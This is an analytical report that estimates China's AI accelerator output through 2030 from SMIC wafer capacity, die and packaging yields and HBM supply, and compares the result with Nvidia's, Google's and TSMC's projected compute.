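| About 2025 | 5 nm class | 20% | Die size unknown | PhoneArena |
| About 2025 | 5 nm class | 60% to 70%, disputed | Die size unknown | Wccftech |
| About 2025 | 5 nm class | About 30%, expected | Die size unknown | SemiWiki |

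(The implied densities assume 665 mm² for the Ascend dies and 137 mm² for the phone processors.)

If CSIS's estimate of a 20% yield for the 910B is right, the phone chip yield should be near the top of the 50% to 70% range. A 50% phone chip yield would mean only about 3% of 910B dies had no defects. Epoch AI's assumption of 70% is therefore a sensible starting point, though Epoch AI chose it only as an illustration.

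These figures mostly describe earlier processes, and none is a measurement of the 950's die, which Epoch AI says SMIC makes on N+3. Morgan Stanley assumed a 30% yield for the 950PR in April 2026, which implies 0.25 to 0.30 defects per square centimetre, depending on the exact die size. Its earlier 30% figure for the 910B implied 0.18. The newer process may have more defects, or the bank may have just reused its old percentage.

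### Losses in packaging

Some working dies are still lost in packaging. According to CSIS, about 75% of 910Cs survived it in early 2025. Patel and colleagues assume that SMIC's partners do worse at this than the large packaging companies ASE and Amkor.

A failed package is a bigger loss than a failed die because it can waste good logic dies and all the memory beside them. Packaging yield therefore matters more than die yield while memory is scarce. If Huawei already has more logic dies than it can use, a higher die yield only adds to the surplus. Raising packaging yield from 75% to 90% would give Huawei 20% more accelerators from the same memory.

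Epoch AI points out that Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of packaging experience, and that fewer export controls apply to their tools. But packaging will get harder. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, which is due in late 2028, while its manufacturing process will become only about 20% denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

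Adding more parts to a package can lower its yield. A 910C has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each of the ten attachments is equally likely to ruin the package, a packaging yield of 75% means that each succeeds about 97% of the time. At the same success rate, only 56% of packages with twenty parts would work. Huawei's packagers would have to halve their failure rate per part to keep the yield at 75%.

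### How a fab learns

A fab improves its yield by finding out what ruins its dies and removing the causes. Engineers inspect wafers after important steps and compare the defects with the dies that later fail electrical tests. They trace a fault to a machine, material or setting, change it, and run more wafers to test the change. This takes many wafers, because rare faults are hard to distinguish from chance in a small sample. It also takes good inspection tools, because without them a fab may not discover a fault until months after the step that caused it.

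CSIS says that low production slowed SMIC's learning and that a lack of American inspection and measurement tools held back its yield. SMIC got some help in early 2025, when it completed a deal for American equipment that two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought and partly left unused. Huawei's fab in Dongguan also helped. CSIS expected SMIC's yield to rise well above 20% as a result, but not to match TSMC's best 7 nm yields, which TSMC achieved with EUV.

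SMIC also learns slowly because its wafers take so long to make. JPMorgan estimates that an Ascend wafer takes six months, so engineers can test a change and see the final results only about twice a year. TSMC takes 90 to 100 days, which allows almost four rounds a year. Fabs can learn faster by testing a few steps at a time, but some faults only appear in a finished chip.

Making phone chips probably helps SMIC improve its AI chip yields, because phone chip wafers go through many of the same machines and steps and can reveal problems that also ruin AI dies. Patel and colleagues say SMIC gives Ascends a fairly small share of its advanced capacity because smaller phone processors make more business sense at current yields. They call their yield forecasts conservative and think SMIC will very likely exceed them as its 7 nm processes mature.

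### Why denser processes can set yields back

Engineers can apply only part of what they learn on one process to the next. SMIC's N+3 is a closely examined example. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which is made on N+3, and compared it with a chip made on TSMC's N6, an older process that uses some EUV. They measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6.

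SMIC made the basic building blocks of its circuits about 18% smaller than on N+2 by reducing their height and the spacing between transistor gates. The Kirin 9030 is almost the same size as its predecessor but has an extra CPU core, six graphics units instead of four, and larger caches.

N+3 is harder to pattern because its finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, compared with 40 nm on both N+2 and N6. SMIC can make 40 nm wiring by coating the sides of printed ridges once, but 32.5 nm takes two rounds of coating and etching, and an error in the first round carries into the second. Ahmad and Wagner found that the finished wires alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, and that their trenches narrow towards the bottom. These wires work, but a smaller error is enough to break one or make it touch its neighbour.

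Each extra step can also ruin dies. Going from two passes to four on a dozen layers adds 24 passes, and if each ruined 1% of the remaining dies, yield would fall by 21%.

Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" for this reason, as Tom's Hardware reported. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that low yields on large dies would keep N+3 from being viable for data-centre chips. Two months later TechInsights was more positive about smaller dies. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei will make more than a million 950s in 2026, the yield is high enough for production, though perhaps not for a profit. The teardown can't show what the yield is, because a chip in a shop-bought phone has already passed its tests.

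N+3 chips also perform worse than the process's density suggests. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core did 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. The gap comes partly from Huawei's core design and partly from the process, since Apple uses newer TSMC nodes. Two of the three core types in Huawei's Kirin couldn't sustain their rated top speeds, which suggests limits on heat, power or stability. A chipmaker can often raise yield by accepting dies that run at a lower speed, but Huawei may have little speed to spare.

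Some analysts at TechInsights, a competitor of SemiAnalysis in chip teardowns, think the N+3 result has attracted too much praise. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* says SMIC has gone from four years behind in 2023 to six years behind. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* puts N+3's density well below that of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Both assessments are compatible with Ahmad and Wagner's findings, because SMIC can improve on its own record even if TSMC improves faster.

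The next step, to N+4, looks harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, but it would probably need the two-round method on two more wiring layers. They expect this step to take longer than the move to N+3 and leave less margin for error. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 970 will probably use N+4 in late 2028, so SMIC may still be fixing the process's early problems in 2030.

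N+4 could even reduce the amount of working logic per wafer. If Huawei kept its dies at 400 mm², an increase in defect density from 0.26 to 0.31 would cancel the benefit of the denser transistors. If it instead fitted the same circuits into a die of about 330 mm², the defect density could rise to about 0.38 before a wafer provided fewer working dies than it does on N+3.

### The same wafers in 2030

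Two years after starting commercial 7 nm production, TSMC had about 0.11 defects per square centimetre, judging by Nvidia's yield. SMIC still had about 0.24 in early 2025, more than three years after its first 7 nm chips, if CSIS's sources were right. To halve that by early 2030, SMIC would have to cut defects by about 13% a year, which seems achievable on a process that it keeps running in large volumes.

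Some of the published targets are much more demanding. Huawei reportedly aims for a 60% yield, which on a 910C-sized die requires a defect density of 0.08 per square centimeter. The 70% yield that Morgan Stanley expected for 2027 requires 0.05, half of what TSMC had in 2020. Both yields would be easier to reach on the 950's smaller die.

For a chip with two 400 mm² dies, die yield and packaging yield together give the following results:

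| Defects per cm² | Die yield | Accelerators per wafer, 75% packaging yield | Accelerators per wafer, 90% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 (50% yield on phone chips) | 13% | 7 | 9 |
| 0.26 (70% yield on phone chips) | 35% | 19 | 23 |
| 0.13 (half of that) | 59% | 32 | 38 |
| 0.11 (TSMC in 2020) | 65% | 35 | 42 |

Halving the defect density and raising packaging yield to 90% would together double the number of accelerators per wafer, from 19 to 38. Perfect yields at both stages would give 71. The first row shows that the starting point matters as much as the improvement. If SMIC's phone chip yield was 50%, SMIC could more than double its output per wafer and still get fewer than 19 accelerators.

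China's average yield will probably lag behind that of SMIC's best lines. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has told SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong. With a licence, Hua Hong won't have to invent the process, but its engineers will still have to get their own machines to work together. Applying SMIC's yield to all of China's new capacity becomes less reasonable as more of that capacity comes from new entrants and Chinese tools.

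Huawei may also use higher yields to make better chips instead of more of them. At 0.13 defects per square centimetre, an 800 mm² die would have the same 35% yield that a 400 mm² die has at 0.26. Huawei could then double the size of its dies, but it would get fewer than half as many dies from each wafer.

Stacked chips would have a similar effect. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with LogicFolding, Huawei's stacking technique, in 2030. If Huawei bonds whole wafers together, it can't reject bad dies first, and a stack is good only if both of its dies work. With 400 mm² dies, only 12% of stacks would be good at today's assumed defect density and 35% at half that density, even if the bonding never failed. Testing the dies first would avoid most of this loss, but Huawei would then have to place them one at a time, very accurately.

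## Chinese output in 2030 beside US and TSMC-based AI compute

China's AI chip output could grow tenfold by 2030 and still fall further behind US designers' output. The wafer and yield figures in the preceding sections allow for 3.4 million to 47 million H100e of Chinese AI chips in 2030, but memory would probably keep the total below about 14 million. Nvidia alone should ship 23 million in 2026, and Epoch AI forecasts nearly 100 million in 2028.

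### Three cases for 2030

The cases below apply the formula from the first section and vary only the number of wafers and the die yield. They all assume that half of China's advanced wafers go to AI chips, whichever company designs them, and that 75% of packages survive assembly. They also assume that every chip resembles the Ascend 950, with two 400 mm² dies and half the arithmetic power of an H100.

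| Case | Wafer starts per month | Die yield | Accelerators per year | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60,000 | 35% | 6.8 million | 3.4 million |
| Middle | 150,000 | 45% | 21.7 million | 10.9 million |
| Fast | 500,000 | 59% | 94.9 million | 47 million |

These cases are calculations from assumed inputs, not predictions. The slow case assumes the frozen scanner fleet and an illustrative present-day defect density. The middle case assumes slightly more capacity than SMIC would have if China kept importing scanners, and about a quarter fewer defects than the slow case. The fast case assumes roughly the government's reported capacity target and half the slow case's defects. Its output is 14 times that of the slow case, mostly because it has 8.3 times as many wafers, with higher yield contributing a factor of 1.7.

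The wafer figures have to be averages for the period that supplies 2030's chips, roughly May 2029 to April 2030. If China's capacity instead grows by a third a year and reaches 150,000 only in December 2030, the middle case falls to 7.8 million H100e. If it doubles every year and reaches 500,000 that December, the fast case falls to 21 million.

### Applying the memory limit

Epoch AI's optimistic memory scenario for 2030 gives Huawei 12 to 18 million H100e, but that range must be converted before it can serve as a ceiling here. The scenario assumes a future chip with only about 95 GB of memory per H100e. A 96 GB Ascend 950DT has 192 GB per H100e, so the chips in the three cases need twice as much memory for the same compute.

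In the scenario, Huawei has 1.2 to 1.7 billion GB of HBM. If that is 65% of the national supply, the share Epoch AI assumes for 2028, China as a whole would have 1.8 to 2.7 billion GB. The last column uses the lower estimate of 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month instead of 2 million.

| Case | Memory needed | H100e, logic only | H100e, optimistic memory | H100e, lower memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.6 billion GB | 3.4 million | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
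| Middle | 2.1 billion GB | 10.9 million | 9 to 10.9 million | 6 to 10 million |
| Fast | 9.1 billion GB | 47 million | 9 to 14 million | 6 to 10 million |

Limited memory supply removes most of the difference between the middle and fast cases. If China more than tripled its wafer output without a similar increase in HBM, most of the extra dies would have no memory. If chips used as little memory per H100e as the one Epoch AI assumes, the optimistic limit would rise to between 18 and 28 million, still far below 47 million. China would need to import HBM or make many more chips like the 950PR, which has slower memory, to use the remaining dies.

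### Huawei and Nvidia from 2025 to 2027

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's by multiplying the number of each company's chips by their rated processing performance. It gives a median and a high estimate for Huawei, and assumes that each new Nvidia chip accounts for 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second.

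| Accelerators produced | Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case | McGuire | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, high case | McGuire | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei | Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | |
| Nvidia | McGuire | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Nvidia | Epoch AI | 4.5 million | 5.9 million | |

In the high case, Huawei's compute equals 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Huawei's output grows fivefold in both cases, but Nvidia's grows much faster because the company makes more chips and each one is more powerful.

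McGuire called the high case "very aggressive", but its 2025 figure is now the usual estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between McGuire's two cases. Epoch AI also estimates fewer Nvidia chips than McGuire assumed, so its 2026 ratio is just under 4%, almost the same as in the high case.

The 2% for 2027 is harder to judge. Four million Ascend 950s would equal 2 million H100e, twice what Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM could support even in 2028, so Huawei would need a lot of memory besides Chinese HBM. But its next chip, the Ascend 960, may arrive earlier than McGuire expected. Huawei originally planned it for late 2027, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025). It now plans to release the chip's two versions in the first and third quarters of that year. If all 4 million chips were 960s, which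 are twice as powerful as 950s, Huawei's ratio to Nvidia would be about 4% instead of 2%.

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, the same analyst estimated that Huawei would have to make 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia, assuming Nvidia made 7 to 8 million chips, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. The CFR article puts the gap at 17 times, close to Epoch AI's 17.5. At that ratio, Huawei would need about 130 million chips.

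According to the interview, 200 million chips would take 11 million wafers, assuming a 30% die yield, a 75% packaging yield and half of the wafers going to AI. That wafer count seems too low, because it fits only chips with one 910B-sized die each, and only if every wafer goes to AI. With two 950-sized dies per chip and half of the wafers going to AI, 200 million chips would take about 25 million wafers, well above the interview's figure of 17 million for TSMC's entire yearly production. Under the same assumptions, even 130 million chips would take 16 million wafers.

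### Nvidia's output in 2028

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output from the amount of memory Nvidia can buy. It assumes Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028, then divides that memory among the company's planned chips. By this estimate, Nvidia produces 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, roughly doubling its output each year.

Huawei's estimated 880,000 H100e in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 0.5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Epoch AI splits that gap into two factors:

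> Nvidia's compute ÷ Huawei's compute = ratio of usable memory × ratio of compute per gigabyte

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total gap | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The memory gap shrinks as China's HBM makers expand and improve their yields, but Nvidia's move to chips that do much more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory cancels about half of China's gain.

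The second factor depends partly on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. Nvidia's main product in 2028 should be the Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI assumes will have 256 GB. Early reports gave it 1 TB, but more recent ones suggest as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce. If Nvidia went back to 1 TB, the same memory supply would support only a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's 2028 output could be closer to 30 million H100e than 100 million. Nvidia is unlikely to do this while HBM is short, but the possibility makes the forecast of 100 million much less certain than the one for 2026.

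### Chip roadmaps

Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, while Nvidia's largest planned increase comes with Rubin in 2026. The figures below count 4-bit operations. Epoch AI assumes the figure for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, and the figures for Huawei's 960 and 970 follow from its planned doublings.

| Chip | Expected date | Trillion 4-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
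| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 2,000 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 4,000 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 8,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 13,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | 38,000 |

The B300 is 6.75 times as powerful as the 950, and Rubin is 17.5 times as powerful as the 950. If Huawei ships the 960 in early 2027 as planned, Rubin will be only about nine times as powerful as Huawei's best chip. The forecasts of a 17-fold gap throughout 2027 may therefore be too pessimistic about that chip, though Huawei would still have to make the 960 in large numbers.

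The 970 should be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would be about four years behind. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation, planned for 2028, to stack two layers of logic made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class A16 process, which would give it nearly four times as many transistors as the 970 in the same footprint. Huawei doesn't plan to stack the logic in an Ascend chip until 2030.

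### Google, Amazon and TSMC's other customers

Comparisons with Nvidia leave out a large and growing part of US production. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. McGuire estimated that Google would make about 3 million TPUs in 2025, with 34% as much compute as all of Nvidia's chips that year. If that ratio held in 2026, Nvidia and Google would together make about 31 million H100e, and Huawei's output would be a little under 3% of that total.

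Adding China's other designers roughly offsets this. ChinaTalk credited them with about 200,000 H100e, compared with Huawei's 700,000. If that ratio held in 2026, China's output would be 1.13 million H100e, or 3.7% of Nvidia's and Google's combined. Cambricon is probably the largest of them. McGuire says its best chip is 80% as powerful as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, so the 500,000 accelerators it planned for 2026 would equal only about 126,000 H100e.

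The best guide to how fast the other US designers are growing is their demand for CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting logic dies beside HBM. Morgan Stanley's forecasts, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, count the packaging wafers each customer needs:

| Customer | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Broadcom | 300,000 | 484,000 |
| AMD | 130,000 | 530,000 |
| Amazon | 88,000 | 126,000 |
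| MediaTek | 40,000 | 180,000 |
| All major customers | 1.38 million | 2.68 million |

Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom and MediaTek. Their combined demand grows by 95%, while Nvidia's grows by a little over half, so Google's output is probably growing faster than Nvidia's. Broadcom also makes network chips, so its wafers can't be converted directly into a number of TPUs. Amazon's demand is about a tenth of Nvidia's, although Chen (2026) reported in September that Amazon's chip unit had secured more of TSMC's 3 nm capacity (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

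AMD's increase is less relevant to AI compute because about half of its 2027 demand is for ordinary server processors, and much of that packaging will happen outside TSMC. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, also links AMD's growing share to demand for processors that run AI agents.

TSMC plans to expand its packaging capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter item based on Taiwanese reporting. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, cites market talk of a similar pace and adds that equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive.

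These plans are consistent with Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia. In that forecast, the average Nvidia chip in 2026 is worth 3.9 H100e. A Rubin Ultra would be worth about 9.6, or 2.5 times as much, if it does half as many 8-bit operations as 4-bit ones, as the Ascend 950 does. If each package delivers 2.5 times as much compute, packaging capacity doubles, and Nvidia's share of the wafers falls from 56% to 45%, Nvidia's output would grow about fourfold to roughly 90 million H100e. Larger packages would reduce that number, because fewer fit on a wafer.

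On UBS's figures, packaging capacity would be tight in 2027 but not far short of demand. If capacity rises evenly from 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 250,000 at the end of 2027, the industry can process 2.46 million wafers that year, and UBS expects demand for 2.475 million. 华尔街见闻 treats UBS's forecast that demand will grow by 89% and monthly capacity by 56% as evidence of a growing shortage, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the first is based on yearly totals and the second on year-end capacity.

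TSMC also has to make enough logic dies. UBS expects AI chips for data centres to account for 72% of demand for its 3 nm process in 2027, up from 35% in 2026, while Apple's share of capacity falls from 38% to 14%. TSMC expects its 2 nm and A16 capacity to grow by 70% a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. The 11-fold rise in AI wafer demand is equivalent to 82% a year.

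TSMC forecasts that its AI accelerator revenue will grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. In October 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, said growth "probably will be higher", according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). TSMC benefits when investors expect growth, but it is also spending heavily on it. The company plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, according to 张's *台积电法说会*.

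### Why Nvidia's sales are not the same as US compute

Nvidia sells its chips all over the world, so its output overstates what it adds to US compute. The ChinaTalk interview puts the US share of global compute at well over 50%. On the other hand, Nvidia's sales leave out Google's and Amazon's chips. These two errors may roughly cancel. If 60% of Nvidia's chips and all of Google's went to US companies in 2026, those companies would gain about 22 million H100e, close to Nvidia's total of 23 million. (The 60% is only an illustration.)

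The comparison also depends on whether one counts chips by location, owner or user. US cloud companies operate data centres abroad, and McGuire notes that US rules let Chinese companies rent American chips through the cloud even when they can't buy them.

China's compute includes many imported chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that at the end of 2025 the US would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million, including 2.7 million Nvidia models made for the Chinese market. The US advantage in this count is only about three to one, partly because weak and powerful chips are counted equally. The count may also overstate China's total, since it includes 1.9 million Ascends from 2024 and 2025, while SemiAnalysis later counted 1.3 million.

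Imports could matter more than new fabs for several years. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026. The H200 has about the same arithmetic power as the H100, so these imports would equal about 3 million H100s. That would be over three times Huawei's estimated output that year and nearly as much as China's output in the slow case for 2030.

### The cases beside Nvidia in 2030

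Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia ends in 2028, so a comparison for 2030 requires an assumption about growth in 2029 and 2030. The table starts from 100 million H100e in 2028. In the middle column, Nvidia's compute grows by 57% a year, in line with TSMC's forecast for AI revenue. This rate is probably low, because new chips usually deliver more arithmetic per dollar, so compute tends to grow faster than revenue.

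| China's output in 2030 | Nvidia stops growing (100 million) | Nvidia grows 57% a year (246 million) | Nvidia doubles each year (400 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: 3.4 million | 3% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Middle, logic only: 10.9 million | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Fast, logic only: 47 million | 47% | 19% | 12% |
| Fast, optimistic memory: 9 to 14 million | 9% to 14% | 4% to 6% | 2% to 3% |

A slower US build-out would raise China's output relative to that of the US, but not close to parity. Even if Nvidia's output stays at its 2028 level, Huawei would make only 12% to 18% as much in Epoch AI's optimistic memory scenario. Output in the middle case would equal half of Nvidia's only if Nvidia made about 22 million H100e in 2030, slightly less than in 2026.

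Shortages of power, memory or packaging could slow Nvidia's growth but would be unlikely to push its output below the 2026 level. A long interruption of TSMC's production in Taiwan could cause a drop that large. TSMC is expanding abroad, but 张 reports that 13 of the 18 or 19 plants it plans to build over the next few years would be in Taiwan.

### Memory bandwidth and better designs

China does better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic performance. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM will have 1.4% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. The 2028 figure is three times Huawei's ratio to Nvidia on arithmetic performance.

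The change is just as large for 2030. A 950DT has about 1.2 times the bandwidth of an H100. If all the chips in the middle case were 950DTs, their combined bandwidth would equal that of 26 million H100s, or about 30% of Nvidia's in 2028, compared with 11% on arithmetic. China's disadvantage in running models could therefore be much smaller than its disadvantage in H100e. This requires enough HBM for every chip, which China would have in the upper two-thirds of the optimistic memory range but not with the lower estimate of DRAM capacity.

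Chinese chips still trail Nvidia's in bandwidth. The 950DT has 4 TB a second, while Nvidia's Rubin has 22, up from 8 in the previous generation. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, had thought that the next generation of Chinese chips might reach parity if the trend since 2017 continued. Bandwidth per chip had grown by about 24% a year for Chinese chips over that period and 13% for others.

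Better designs could also raise China's output, but only if they get more compute from each wafer. Huawei plans to put more silicon in each 970 package, which would make a better chip but leave compute per wafer about the same. SMIC's next process, with 20% denser transistors, would raise the middle case from 10.9 million to 13 million H100e.

The circuits themselves have more room for improvement. Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300, has two dies near the maximum size of 850 mm², which together have a little over twice the 950's total area. If Rubin's two main dies are about as large, Rubin does roughly eight times as much 4-bit arithmetic per square millimetre as the 950, although its transistors are only twice as dense. The remaining factor of four must come from differences such as the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed and power. Nvidia also moved input and output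 circuits onto separate dies, which left more space for arithmetic.

Huawei could copy some of this without EUV. If it doubled the arithmetic per square millimetre, the middle case would reach about 22 million H100e, or 9% of Nvidia's output assuming 57% growth. Each H100e would also need half as much memory if Huawei kept the same amount in each chip. Improvements like these are probably the most plausible reason the cases could be much too low.

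Better software could raise real performance without changing the H100e count. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system generated nearly five times as much text per chip with one software framework as with another. Huawei's software is less mature, so it may have more room to improve. But when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei's own engineers couldn't complete the training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

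Huawei can also link more chips into one system, with 8,192 in its newest design compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This helps with models that are too large for a few chips. Linking chips doesn't increase the total supply, and McGuire calculated that even the high case would supply only enough for about 600 such systems by 2027.

### How fast China would have to grow

China's estimated output of 1.13 million H100e in 2026 is about 5% of Nvidia's. That output has to grow as fast as Nvidia's to keep the ratio, and faster for four years in a row to raise it.

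| Nvidia's growth after 2028 | China's yearly growth to stay at 5% in 2030 | To reach 10% | To reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 117% |
| 57% a year | 81% | 116% | 172% |
| Doubling each year | 104% | 144% | 207% |

From the same starting point, China's output grows by 31% a year in the slow case, 76% in the middle case and 155% in the logic-only fast case. In the middle case, China therefore gains on Nvidia only if Nvidia's growth slows below 57% a year after 2028.

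Growth of 81% a year is difficult but possible for the logic dies. A rise in yield from 35% to 59% over the four years would contribute 14% a year. If SMIC's capacity also grew by a third each year, to about 190,000 wafers a month, the share of advanced wafers going to AI would still have to double by 2030. That could happen if Huawei gave up part of its phone business, since AI chips probably used a small share of those wafers in 2026.

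The memory would be harder to obtain. China would need to make about 12 million H100e in 2030, in the upper half of the range possible in the optimistic scenario with chips like the 950. About 370,000 H100e of Huawei's 2026 total also depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. If that supply ended, Huawei would have to more than double the rest of its output every year to keep its present ratio to Nvidia.
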